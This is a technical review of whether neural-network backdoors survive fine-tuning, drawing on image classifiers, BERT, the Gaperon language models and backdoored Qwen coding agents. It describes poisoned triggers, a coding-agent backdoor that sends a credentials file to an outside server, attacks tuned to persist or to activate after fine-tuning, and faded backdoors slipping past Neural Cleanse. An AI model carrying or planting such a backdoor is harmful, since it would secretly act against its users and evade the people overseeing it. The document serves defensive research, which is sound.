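The aliasing backdoor's 98.90% success rate is weaker evidence for early-layer persistence than it looks, because the attack had an advantage that the others lacked. BadNets uses one patch for every image, whereas the aliasing attack computes a new trigger for each image and target. Such computed changes can fool many networks to some extent without any backdoor. In the last row of the table, they succeeded 31.87% of the time on an untouched network, more often than the BadNets patch did after fine-tuning. The altered layer accounts for the other 67 percentage points. The 98.90% is also a single measurement taken after fine-tuning, so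 it doesn't show how much the success rate fell.

Wei and colleagues' tests on four other image datasets are more informative about whether the backdoor survives. They fine-tuned two networks on each dataset, once updating only the last layer and once updating every layer. If changes to the first layer damaged the backdoor, updating all layers should have lowered its success rate. The rate fell in only two of the eight comparisons, by 4 and 13 percentage points, and stayed the same or rose in the others. The attacker computes the triggers from the original backdoored network, so the first layer must still have responded to them in much the same way after fine-tuning.

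Wei and colleagues think the backdoor lasts because gradients are smaller in early layers and because removing it would hardly change the training loss. They don't test these two explanations separately.

### Detecting a trigger and acting on it

The BadNets result fits poorly with premise 2. Its trigger is a fixed patch of pixels, about as low-level as a trigger can be, yet fine-tuning removed three quarters of the attack's success. This is probably because the network needs both a patch detector and a link from the detector to the wrong label, and that link has to pass through the late layers, where fine-tuning changes the most.

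A simplified model that Ramasesh and colleagues use to study forgetting makes the distinction clear. They write the network's output as

$$f(x) = \sum_{\mu} \theta_\mu \, g_\mu(x),$$

where each $g_\mu(x)$ is a feature that the lower layers compute from the input $x$, and $\theta_\mu$ is the weight that the last layer gives it. During the second task, they hold every feature fixed and let only the last layer learn. Even then the network can forget, because its answers depend on the last layer's weights as well as the features.

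Suppose a backdoored digit classifier is given an image of a seven with the trigger in the corner. The trigger detector adds 5 to the score for zero, and the shape of the digit adds 3 to the score for seven, so the classifier outputs zero. Fine-tuning on clean digits then strengthens the link from that shape to seven until the shape adds 6. The classifier now outputs seven, although the detector is unchanged and still adds 5 to the score for zero. Fine-tuning has suppressed the backdoor, but its whole mechanism is still in the weights, and further training could reactivate it.

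Li, Song and colleagues saw something similar in BERT. They fine-tuned a model containing their early-layer backdoor, then predicted the label from each layer's output. When the trigger was present, the lower layers still gave the attacker's label, and fine-tuning had weakened the effect only in the top few layers.

In larger language models too, the layers that detect a trigger can be far from the layers that act on it. The Gaperon models' developers planted a harmless backdoor during initial training, so that three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the backdoor's path through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight version. They replaced the embeddings of the trigger's tokens with random noise so that the model stayed in English, then restored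 the original activity of one component at a time to see how much of the French came back.

Layers 3 to 7 combined the pieces of the trigger, as expected from premise 2, and the middle layers mostly passed the signal along. The last layer made the largest single contribution, and restoring one component there brought back about 62% of the effect. This backdoor therefore depends on both early and late layers.

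Features that detect the trigger may not help produce the behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) split the activity inside the same models into thousands of features and switched some of them off. Many features picked out the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the French output. Other features, in the stream of information that runs from layer to layer, did control it, and switching off a selected group of these cut the rate of French by up to 79 percentage points. Finding a trigger detector in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor depends on that layer.

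The link to the output can also use a mechanism the network already has. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that the attention components most involved with Gaperon's triggers overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. None of these three studies fine-tuned the models, so they don't show which part of the backdoor would fail first. But fine-tuning that preserved the model's French would presumably preserve much of this link.

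The same idea offers another explanation for the aliasing backdoor's survival. BadNets trains the network to link a patch to a certain label, an artificial rule that clean data doesn't reinforce. The aliasing backdoor instead gives the later layers dog-like features when the input is a cat, and fine-tuning on clean photos keeps those layers good at recognizing dogs. Its advantage over BadNets could come from this use of ordinary dog recognition as much as from its place in the first layer, and Wei and colleagues' comparison can't separate the two.

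Premises 1 and 2 can support a claim about where a backdoor's mechanism is, including its link to the output, but not about what the trigger looks like. Wenger and colleagues' dot-sticker and sunglasses backdoors both depended on the last two layers, so fine-tuning those layers could disturb either one. Retraining only the last layer changes neither the features that detect a green car nor those that detect a patch of pixels.

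## Does clean data push against a trigger it never contains?

Premise 3 is that clean data exerts no pressure on a backdoor if the trigger never appears in it. Premise 4 is that clean data corrects the model's response to features that do appear. Both are exactly true of a model with two weights. Real networks differ from that model in ways that can make a backdoor weaker or more durable.

### A backdoor with one weight

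Suppose a model takes two numbers and outputs

$$f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2.$$

Here $x_1$ is the ordinary content of the input, and $x_2$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is always $x_1$, so a clean model has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. The backdoored model has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 5$, so its output is correct on every input without the trigger and 5 too high on every input with it.

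If the loss is half the squared error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(f - x_1)^2$, its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (f - x_1)\,x_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (f - x_1)\,x_2.$$

The slope for each weight is the model's error times the input that weight multiplies. If $x_2$ is 0 throughout the clean data, the slope for $w_2$ is always zero, so $w_2$ stays at 5 however many steps training runs.

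Now let the trigger appear in a share $p$ of the data, with correct labels. Assume that $x_1$ averages zero and is independent of $x_2$, so that the two weights don't interfere with each other. The model's error is then $w_2 x_2$, and the average slope for $w_2$ is $p\,w_2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the average slope gives

$$w_2^{\text{new}} = w_2 - 0.1\,p\,w_2 = (1 - 0.1p)\,w_2.$$

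| Share of clean data with the trigger | Weight decay | $w_2$ after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5 |
| 0.01% | None | 4.95 |
| 1% | None | 1.84 |
| 10% | None | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.84 |

The last row adds weight decay, a common part of training that pulls every weight $w$ toward zero by adding $\lambda w$ to its slope. With $\lambda = 0.01$, weight decay shrinks the weight of an absent trigger exactly as fast as correct labels do when the trigger is in 1% of the data. It also pulls $w_1$ toward zero, but the clean data counteracts this, and $w_1$ settles at about 0.99 if $x_1$ has a variance of 1.

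So even in this simple model, an absent trigger stays intact only without weight decay. In practice, weight decay is often much weaker than 0.01. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues used 0.0005 with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and eventually makes steps about ten times as large. At those settings, weight decay would take about 14,000 steps to halve $w_2$.

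The result depends on how often the feature appears and how long training lasts, not on whether $x_2$ stands for a patch of pixels or a green car. Without weight decay, halving $w_2$ takes about 690 steps if the trigger is in 1% of the data and about 69,000 if it is in 0.01%. A semantic trigger that occurs once in 10,000 examples therefore survives fine-tuning nearly as well as one that never occurs, and an attacker has good reason to choose a rare trigger anyway.

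The labels also have to contradict the backdoor, as with the green cars. If the correct answer to triggered inputs were $x_1 + c$, fine-tuning would move $w_2$ toward $c$ instead of zero.

The same reasoning works for linear models with any number of weights, as long as the data leaves some of them undetermined. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, show that gradient descent then ends at whichever perfect solution is closest to the starting weights:

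$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + X^{+}(y - X w_{\text{old}}).$$

The rows of $X$ are the new inputs, $y$ holds their correct answers, and $X^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $X$, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix doesn't have one. The change in the weights is a weighted sum of the new inputs, whatever the errors $y - Xw_{\text{old}}$ are. The weights therefore stay the same along any direction at right angles to all of those inputs. For example, $w_2$ keeps its old value when every clean input has the form $(x_1, 0)$.

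Such unused directions also allow a classifier to learn a backdoor in the first place. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) considers linear classifiers whose inputs have $d$ dimensions, of which the clean data fills only $s$. It measures spare capacity as roughly the number of extra patterns a classifier can fit without changing its answers on clean data. That number is at least $d - s$. It is zero when the clean data fills a solid convex region.

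Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a linear model trained with one poisoned example gives the same outputs on clean data as its clean counterpart if the clean data has zero mean and zero variance in that example's direction. The two models therefore have the same loss on clean data, so gradient descent on that data doesn't favor the one without the backdoor.

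### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes any backdoor, whatever its trigger. The proof assumes that the losses on clean and poisoned data are both strongly convex. A loss $L$ is strongly convex if there is some $\sigma > 0$ such that, for any two settings of the weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\big(\nabla L(\theta) - \nabla L(\theta')\big)^{\top}(\theta - \theta') \ge \sigma \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert^2.$$

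In other words, the loss curves upward at no less than a fixed rate in every direction, like a bowl with a single lowest point.

The backdoored model $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ starts at the lowest point of the combined loss, which includes the poisoned data. The lowest point of the clean loss is $\theta_0^*$, a model with no backdoor. The proof begins by limiting the distance between them:

$$\lVert \theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta_0^* \rVert \le \frac{\alpha \lVert \nabla L_{\text{poison}}(\theta_0^*) \rVert}{\alpha \sigma_p + (1 - \alpha)\sigma_b},$$

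where $\alpha$ is the poisoned fraction of the data, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are the values of $\sigma$ for the poisoned and clean losses. A standard result about gradient descent on strongly convex losses then guarantees that the remaining distance shrinks at least in proportion to one over the number of steps. Putting the two together, fine-tuning comes within $\epsilon$ of the clean model after

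$$\frac{\alpha \gamma_p}{\epsilon\,(\alpha \sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b)}$$

steps, where $\gamma_p$ is a constant that limits how sharply the poisoned loss can vary.

The theorem doesn't contradict the two-weight model, where a backdoor can last forever, because it assumes strong convexity and that model's clean loss isn't strongly convex. If the trigger is absent and there is no weight decay, the average clean loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}v(w_1 - 1)^2$, where $v$ is the variance of $x_1$. This loss doesn't depend on $w_2$, so the backdoored weights $(1, 5)$ and the clean weights $(1, 0)$ both minimize it. The gradient is zero at both, which makes the left side of the inequality 0 and the right side $25\sigma$, so the inequality fails for every positive $\sigma$. The theorem therefore excludes the case that premise 3 describes.

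If the trigger appears in a share $p$ of the data or training uses weight decay $\lambda$, the loss gains a term $\tfrac{1}{2}(p + \lambda)w_2^2$, so it is no longer flat along $w_2$. Both the theorem and the example then imply that training will remove the backdoor. But removal is slow when $p + \lambda$ is small. This slowness is less apparent in the theorem because its learning rate can start at $1/\sigma_b$. With $p = 0.01$ and no weight decay, that rate would be 100, which is a thousand times the rate in the example and far too high for an ordinary network.

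Large networks are more like the trough. In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) consider a network with $m$ weights that must satisfy $n$ constraints, where $n < m$. Its perfect solutions generally form a continuous surface with $m - n$ dimensions. Because the surface is curved, the loss isn't convex even close to a solution, let alone strongly convex.

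Liu, Zhu and Belkin show that sufficiently wide networks satisfy a weaker condition around their starting weights, for some $\mu > 0$:

$$\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2 \ge \mu L(\theta).$$

The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, which is enough for gradient descent to reach a perfect solution quickly, but not necessarily any particular one. The two-weight model satisfies this condition with $\mu = 2v$, and fine-tuning leaves its backdoor unchanged because its clean loss is zero from the start. Fine-tuning may therefore fail to remove a backdoor even when it is guaranteed to succeed at its own task.

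The deep-network experiments by Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also depart from their theorem. Under the theorem, poisoning a larger fraction of the data should always make the backdoor take longer to remove. In the networks, this was true only up to a point, after which more poisoning made the backdoor disappear sooner.

### When the trigger shares weights with clean inputs

In a real network, a trigger may not have weights of its own. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) applies the reasoning behind premise 3 to networks where it does. Neurons that respond only to the trigger are dormant on clean inputs. The network's clean accuracy doesn't depend on their weights, so clean data produces no gradient to change them.

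The paper's results can be used to test this explanation because they cover both ordinary backdoors, which had dormant neurons of their own, and backdoors built to use the same neurons as clean inputs. If separate neurons protect a backdoor, the ordinary ones should survive fine-tuning better.

| Network | Separate neurons: success before and after | Shared neurons: success before and after |
|---|---|---|
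| Face recognition | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77.0% → 43.5% | 78.0% → 52.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign network fits the prediction. In face recognition, fine-tuning removed both backdoors, and in speech recognition, the backdoor with shared neurons survived slightly better.

One likely reason is that the backdoor depends on more than a few dormant neurons. Those neurons were in the last convolutional layer, and the layers beneath them also process clean inputs. If fine-tuning changes those layers, the trigger may no longer activate the dormant neurons as strongly. The layers above can also change enough to outweigh the trigger, as in the earlier example of the seven.

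Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) measured the gradients directly in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They put a Blend backdoor into an 18-layer network and fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images. The attack success rate dropped only from 97.71% to 82.22%. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients were tiny for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, and about the same size for the neurons most involved in the backdoor as for unrelated ones.

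Under premise 3, the gradients would instead be small for the trigger's neurons and larger elsewhere. Zhu, Wei and colleagues' explanation is that the network already classified the clean images well, so there was little left to correct. In the two-weight model, a slope is the error times the input, so it is zero if either one is zero. A network that makes almost no errors on clean data can therefore keep a backdoor even if the backdoor shares every weight with the main task.

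*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracks the loss on clean and triggered inputs while fine-tuning networks with four different backdoors. Because ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only the clean loss, the networks often remained in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", where they still give the attacker's answer to triggered inputs.

However, a backdoor doesn't always survive fine-tuning just because the model fits clean data well. In the setup where Blend survived, Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning cut BadNets' success rate from 93.79% to 1.70%. BadNets' small patch and Blend's faint overlay are both artificial marks that clean photos lack, so their absence from the data can't explain why Blend survived and BadNets didn't.

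How an attacker inserts a backdoor can also affect whether it survives fine-tuning. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports on networks trained on German traffic signs and then fine-tuned on Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, while one written into the weights by hand disappeared after one pass through the data. A backdoor built into the network's architecture, which fine-tuning doesn't change, remained.

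The two-weight model helps explain why a trigger's absence from clean data is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning will weaken it. Suppose the trigger detector responds slightly to every clean input, so that $x_2$ is 0.1 instead of 0. The average slope for $w_2$ is then $0.1^2 \times w_2 = 0.01\,w_2$, the same as if the full trigger appeared in 1% of the data, so $w_2$ shrinks just as quickly. This could explain why fine-tuning in Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' BERT experiment weakened triggers that only resembled tokens in the data.

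But the faint response adds 0.5 to every clean output, so a network could learn to subtract a constant 0.5 during the poisoned training. It would then have no error on clean inputs, and fine-tuning on them wouldn't change $w_2$. Overlap with clean data lets fine-tuning alter a backdoor only if the model still makes errors on that data.

### Early exposure and isolated features

When a model learns something may affect whether it stores it in separate or shared features. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a network of two linear layers that learns three tasks in a row. The tasks represent a language model's initial training, its training in a special skill, and a later user's fine-tuning. Some features are active only in the data for the special skill, while others are active in all three tasks but have different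 correct values in each.

During the user's fine-tuning, the isolated features have zero gradient, so they survive, just as $w_2$ does when the trigger is absent. Fine-tuning overwrites the shared features that have conflicting values, so the skill lasts better if the network stored some of it in isolated features.

With two layers, though, training can't always strengthen an isolated feature. The feature's strength is the product of a weight in each layer, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other, so if both are zero, neither changes. In this model, mixing a little of the special data into the initial training lets the isolated features start to grow. Without that early data, the network can learn the skill only by altering shared features.

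Feng and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 135 million weights. They mixed varying amounts of text about music into the initial training, trained all the models on music until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Before the chemistry training, early exposure made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music text. Afterward, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less. A model with 1 billion weights showed a similar benefit.

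The researchers couldn't control what the public 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model had seen in its initial training, so they looked at how familiar each example was to it at that stage. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the model had forgotten familiar examples about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones that it had predicted equally well just before the fine-tuning.

None of these experiments involved a backdoor, and they don't show that the models used isolated features. If the mechanism carries over to backdoors, a backdoor from the initial training should outlast the same backdoor added later by fine-tuning. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues usually found this in image networks. Both cases used the same triggers, so the triggers' appearance can't explain the difference.

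### How a clean update changes a backdoor

In a large network, a single step of fine-tuning can change some weights in the backdoor's favor and others against it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for the net effect. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably shows the target behavior on triggered inputs. Let $G_{\text{bd}}$ be its gradient and $G_{\text{cl}}$ the gradient of the clean loss. After one clean step with learning rate $\eta$, the backdoor loss is

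$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\, G_{\text{cl}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}.$$

The product $G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A weight that clean inputs never use contributes zero, as premise 3 requires. A shared weight contributes positively if moving it in one direction lowers both losses, and negatively if lowering one loss raises the other. So clean data can weaken or strengthen a backdoor even if it never contains the trigger.

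Zhan and colleagues draw two factors from the formula. The backdoor's initial strength is the negative logarithm of its loss before fine-tuning, with a tiny constant added to the loss to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Gradient compatibility is

$$C = \frac{G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\text{bd}} \rVert},$$

the part of the clean gradient that points in the same direction as the backdoor's. A positive value predicts that a clean step will reinforce the backdoor, and a negative value predicts that it will erode it.

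The experiment used three backdoored Qwen models as coding agents, which fix software problems by reading files and running commands. The trigger was an odd comment in the code, and the target behavior was running a command that sends a file of credentials to an outside server. The models were first fine-tuned on clean records of successful work (supervised fine-tuning), then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for solving further problems.

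| Model size | Compatibility at the start | Success at the start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The clean records almost certainly didn't contain the odd comment, yet supervised fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate by at least 80 percentage points in every model. This is strong evidence against premise 3 as stated. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning trains the model to choose a sensible next command, and producing a malicious one depends on much of the same computation.

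Compatibility was negative in all three models, which correctly predicted that the backdoor would decline. The backdoor lasted best in the 7-billion-weight model, where compatibility was least negative, but that model also had the strongest backdoor to begin with, and three models are too few to separate the effects of the two factors.

Reinforcement learning made little difference. Each percentage in the table comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one point is a single case. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't explain the increase. Reinforcement learning ran for only 150 steps, compared with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning, and a longer run might weaken backdoors at least as much as supervised fine-tuning does.

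To study strength and compatibility more directly, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model, changing each factor while holding the other only roughly constant. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the success rate after supervised fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, the success rate generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. They also found that an attacker who increases both factors before releasing a model can make its backdoor considerably more persistent.

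The formula predicts the effect of one small step and can be wrong over many. In the two-weight model with the trigger in 1% of the data, the backdoor starts at full strength, so the backdoor loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(5 - w_2)^2$, and its gradient are both zero, and the formula predicts no change. This is almost right for the first step, which lowers $w_2$ only from 5 to 4.995 and raises the backdoor loss to 0.0000125. After 1,000 steps, though, $w_2$ is 1.84 and the loss is about 5. Compatibility at the start is therefore a clue to whether a backdoor will survive, but a reliable forecast would require measuring it throughout fine-tuning.

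### Why lightly poisoned backdoors can last longer

In the two-weight model, a backdoor with its own weights is the most likely to survive fine-tuning. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found what looks like the opposite in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of CIFAR-10 using four attacks, then tried full fine-tuning and linear probing, which updates only the last layer.

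With at least 10% of the data poisoned, full fine-tuning and linear probing both worked well against BadNets and Blend, and linear probing cut the attack success rate to below 5%. With 1% poisoned, both methods failed. BadNets still succeeded 99.83% of the time after full fine-tuning and 100% after linear probing. For Blend, the success rates were 82.36% and 98.98%.

Min and colleagues looked for the cause in the features that reach the last layer. They plotted these features for the Blend backdoor using t-SNE, which reduces data with many dimensions to two but can distort distances. At 10% poisoning, the triggered images formed their own cluster. At 1%, they were mixed in with clean images of the target class, which Min and colleagues call entanglement. If a triggered image and a real member of the target class have nearly the same features when they reach the last layer, retraining that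 layer can hardly give them different labels.

To test this, they forced the features to change by resetting the last layer to random weights, freezing it, and training only the layers beneath. The attack success rate, averaged over the four attacks at 1% and 0.5% poisoning, fell from 89.94% to 15.11%, compared with 74.36% after ordinary full fine-tuning. Clean accuracy dropped by about 3 percentage points. Resetting the last layer and then training the whole network left the success rate at 52.60%, so the new last layer alone doesn't account for the improvement.

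These results are consistent with the two-weight model. In that model, clean inputs never activate the trigger's weight, but triggered images that form their own cluster can still share many features with clean ones. If they do, fine-tuning the last layer on clean images also changes the scores of triggered images, and the cluster contains no clean images to keep those scores stable.

Entangled backdoors may even benefit from clean data. The target class in these experiments was airplanes. If a triggered photo of a frog has the features of an airplane by the time it reaches the last layer, every clean airplane in the fine-tuning set helps maintain the link between those features and the airplane label, which the backdoor uses. The backdoor's gradient compatibility, in Zhan and colleagues' terms, might be close to zero or positive, although nobody has measured it in these networks. The aliasing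 backdoor may have the same advantage.

A backdoor could therefore be safe if its trigger has no overlap with clean inputs or overlaps closely with the target class, and most vulnerable in between. Evron and colleagues find a similar pattern when a linear model learns two tasks in sequence: forgetting is worst when the angle between the tasks' inputs is intermediate. The tasks don't interfere when their inputs are at right angles, and learning one largely preserves the other when the inputs nearly coincide. But their analysis assumes that a single model can fit both tasks perfectly, which is impossible for a backdoor once the clean data contains correctly labeled triggers.

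The share of poisoned data can't be the whole explanation either. Zhu, Wei and colleagues poisoned 10% of the same dataset with Blend, in a very similar network, and the backdoor kept most of its success after fine-tuning. Min and colleagues could remove it at that rate. The two groups used different fine-tuning settings, which may be enough to change the outcome. Still, Min and colleagues' BadNets patch was easy to remove at 10% poisoning and almost untouched at 1%, even though it looked the same and was equally absent from clean photos at both rates.

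## Pixel-pattern and semantic triggers in image models

The same trigger can survive fine-tuning in one experiment and vanish in another, as Min and colleagues' BadNets patch did, so a fair comparison of pixel patterns and semantic triggers must test both in the same experiment. Few image studies do this, and only one of them reports how long each kind lasts. In that study, a fixed pixel pattern lasted 4 to 13 times as long as three semantic triggers, which is the strongest support from image networks for the argument that low-level backdoors persist longer. But a fainter pixel pattern in the same study faded sooner than all three semantic triggers, and the triggers were not tested under equal conditions.

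### Pixel patterns through repeated updates

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues simulated a deployed classifier whose inputs slowly change. They trained a small image network, ResNet-9, on half of the training images from either CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then updated it 15 times with new images, rotating the digits by another 4 degrees and shifting the hue of the photographs slightly further each time. Without updates, the network's accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs. Each update was ordinary fine-tuning, with five epochs (passes through the data) at a constant learning rate of 0.01.

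The attacker poisoned 10% of the data once, either in the initial training or in the first update, using BadNets, Blend or WaNet. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues then counted the clean updates, up to 14, for which the attack success rate stayed above 50%, and averaged the counts over five networks. They call this count the backdoor's survivability.

All three backdoors faded on both datasets, while clean accuracy held steady. None of the clean updates contained a trigger, so premise 3 fails here too. The backdoors faded faster when the images drifted further at each update. That fits the earlier point that fine-tuning changes a network more when the network makes more errors on the new data.

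More visible triggers lasted longer. Survivability increased with the size of the BadNets patch and the strength of the Blend overlay and WaNet warp, and it was lowest for WaNet, the hardest of the three to see. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues think obvious triggers distort the network's decision boundaries more. They suggest that real objects might make especially good triggers, since an object can be large without looking suspicious. They didn't test this, but if they are right, a trigger such as sunglasses could outlast a small patch.

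The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which stealthier triggers tend to fail more easily under heavy image transformations. These transformations alter the trigger rather than the model's weights, so the finding doesn't imply that stealthier triggers are also less likely to survive fine-tuning.

Counting updates above a threshold has a drawback, because the count depends on where the backdoor starts as well as how fast it fades. Suppose the success rate starts at $A_0$ and each update multiplies it by $r$. It stays above 50% for as long as

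$$k < \frac{\ln(2A_0)}{\ln(1/r)},$$

where $k$ is the number of updates. If each update removes 5% of the remaining success, a backdoor that starts at 100% survives 13 updates, and one that starts at 80.5% survives only 9. This matters for WaNet, which reached just 80.5% on the digits when the attacker poisoned the first update. It can't explain the results for poison in the initial training at the standard 10% rate, where all three backdoors started at 99% or more.

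A partly faded backdoor can also be harder to find. The detection method Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an image that sends nearly all inputs to one class. It gives each network an anomaly score, which exceeds 2 and raises an alarm if some class needs an unusually small change. On CIFAR-10, the average score for BadNets networks fell from 3.13 before any update to 1.00 after one clean update. For Blend it fell from 3.35 to 1.52, and for WaNet from 2.44 to 0.87. Neural Cleanse normally looks for a change that works on 99% of images, which a weakened trigger no longer does. When Li, Bhagoji and colleagues lowered this to 50%, the average score for clean networks rose to 2.27, so the method raised false alarms.

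### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate affected backdoor survival much more than the length of training did. Going from 5 to 20 epochs per update made little difference. Raising the constant learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the survivability of all three backdoors to zero, but it also did lasting damage to the classifier. After 15 updates, accuracy was down to 91% on the digits and 60% on the photographs.

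Varying the learning rate avoided most of that damage. In each update, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues raised the rate steadily from 0 to 0.5 and then lowered it back to 0. One such update removed the backdoor in most cases, and after 15 updates the networks were still 99% accurate on digits and 91% accurate on photographs.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, had similar success with a schedule they call super-fine-tuning. The learning rate swings repeatedly between 0.0003 and 0.1 for the first ten epochs, then between 0.0003 and 0.001. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning in two situations. In the first, a user gives a backdoored network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 a new last layer and adapts it to CIFAR-10. In the second, the user keeps the same task and fine-tunes on a clean copy of the original training images.

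| Situation | Trigger | Success before | After 100 ordinary epochs | With the changing schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | BadNets | 94.5% | 22.1% | 9.6%, within three epochs |
| Same task | Blend | 99.8% | 97.8% | 8.1% |

The attacker's original label doesn't exist in the new task, so success there means the model assigns triggered images to one particular class. With ten classes, about 10% of images would fall into any given class by chance, so neither backdoor had a noticeable effect after the changing schedule.

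The two rows differ in both trigger and situation, so they don't show that Blend is the more durable trigger. A network with a new last layer starts fine-tuning with many errors to correct, whereas one fine-tuned again on its own training images starts with very few. Zhu, Wei and colleagues found Blend far more durable than BadNets on a single task, but in federated learning, as described below, a faint overlay was by far the less durable trigger.

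Sha and colleagues also varied the constant learning rate in the second situation. At 0.0001, the backdoor was still strong after 100 epochs. At 0.001, it faded gradually over the same period, and at 0.1 it was gone within one epoch, with some loss of clean accuracy. Two experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same trigger by choosing different learning rates.

The amount of clean data can matter just as much. The changing schedule cut Blend's success rate to 4.4% with 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but with 10% the rate was still 95.4%. A higher peak made up for the missing data on CIFAR-100, where raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 with 10% of the images cut Blend's success rate from 98.8% to 0.4%. The higher peak also lowered accuracy, which fell from 91.9% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10.

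Sha and colleagues' intuition is that large steps make the network forget the trigger, while small ones preserve the network's ability. A fuller explanation may be that large steps move the weights away from settings that suit both the main task and the backdoor. The smaller steps then restore performance on the main task, because the clean data supplies the right answers, but nothing in that data restores the backdoor.

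Whether a backdoor survives also depends on which layers the user trains. The BadEncoder attack puts the backdoor in the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features. In one test, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the user trained only a new classifier on top of the encoder, but success dropped to 12.7% within one epoch when the user fine-tuned every layer.

A low success rate after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a backdoor is completely gone. After fine-tuning had cut a BadNets backdoor's success rate from 95.4% to 7.3%, Sha and colleagues trained the network on poisoned data again. The success rate returned to 93.5% within two epochs, while a network that had never been backdoored needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. The first network had probably retained some of what it had learned about the trigger.

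The schedules were also tested on backdoors that were not designed to withstand fine-tuning. Many later attacks are designed to withstand it, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes one that stays hidden in the released network and becomes active when the user fine-tunes it. Neither group tried a semantic trigger, so whether a changing learning rate works equally well on those is an open question.

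### Planted and natural biases

Networks also pick up shortcuts that no attacker planted. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) asked whether such biases survive when a network is adapted to a new task, using a backdoor as an artificial test case. They added a yellow square to some dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. The labels stayed correct, so the network learned to associate the square with dogs. They then fine-tuned the network on other datasets that had no squares.

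Their success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies once the square is added. Any wrong answer counts, and a square can cause errors just by covering part of an object, so they compared each network with one trained on unaltered photographs.

When Salman and colleagues retrained only the last layer on a range of new datasets, the square caused more errors in the networks that had been trained on dog photographs containing it. The effect was smaller but still present when they fine-tuned every layer. The number of dog photographs with the square made no consistent difference to how much of the effect survived.

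Salman and colleagues then tested clearly semantic features. In one experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which people appeared only with the dogs. After they fine-tuned it on photographs without people, the presence of a person still made the network more likely to answer "dog". In another, a network learned to classify faces as old or young from a dataset with too many old men and young women. They fine-tuned it only on women, half of them old and half young, but it was still more likely to call a man old. Both biases survived full fine-tuning and last-layer retraining.

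Associations with people and gender thus survived fine-tuning as well as the association with a yellow square did when the new data lacked these features. Salman and colleagues explain this with the linear argument from the previous section, which applies to any feature.

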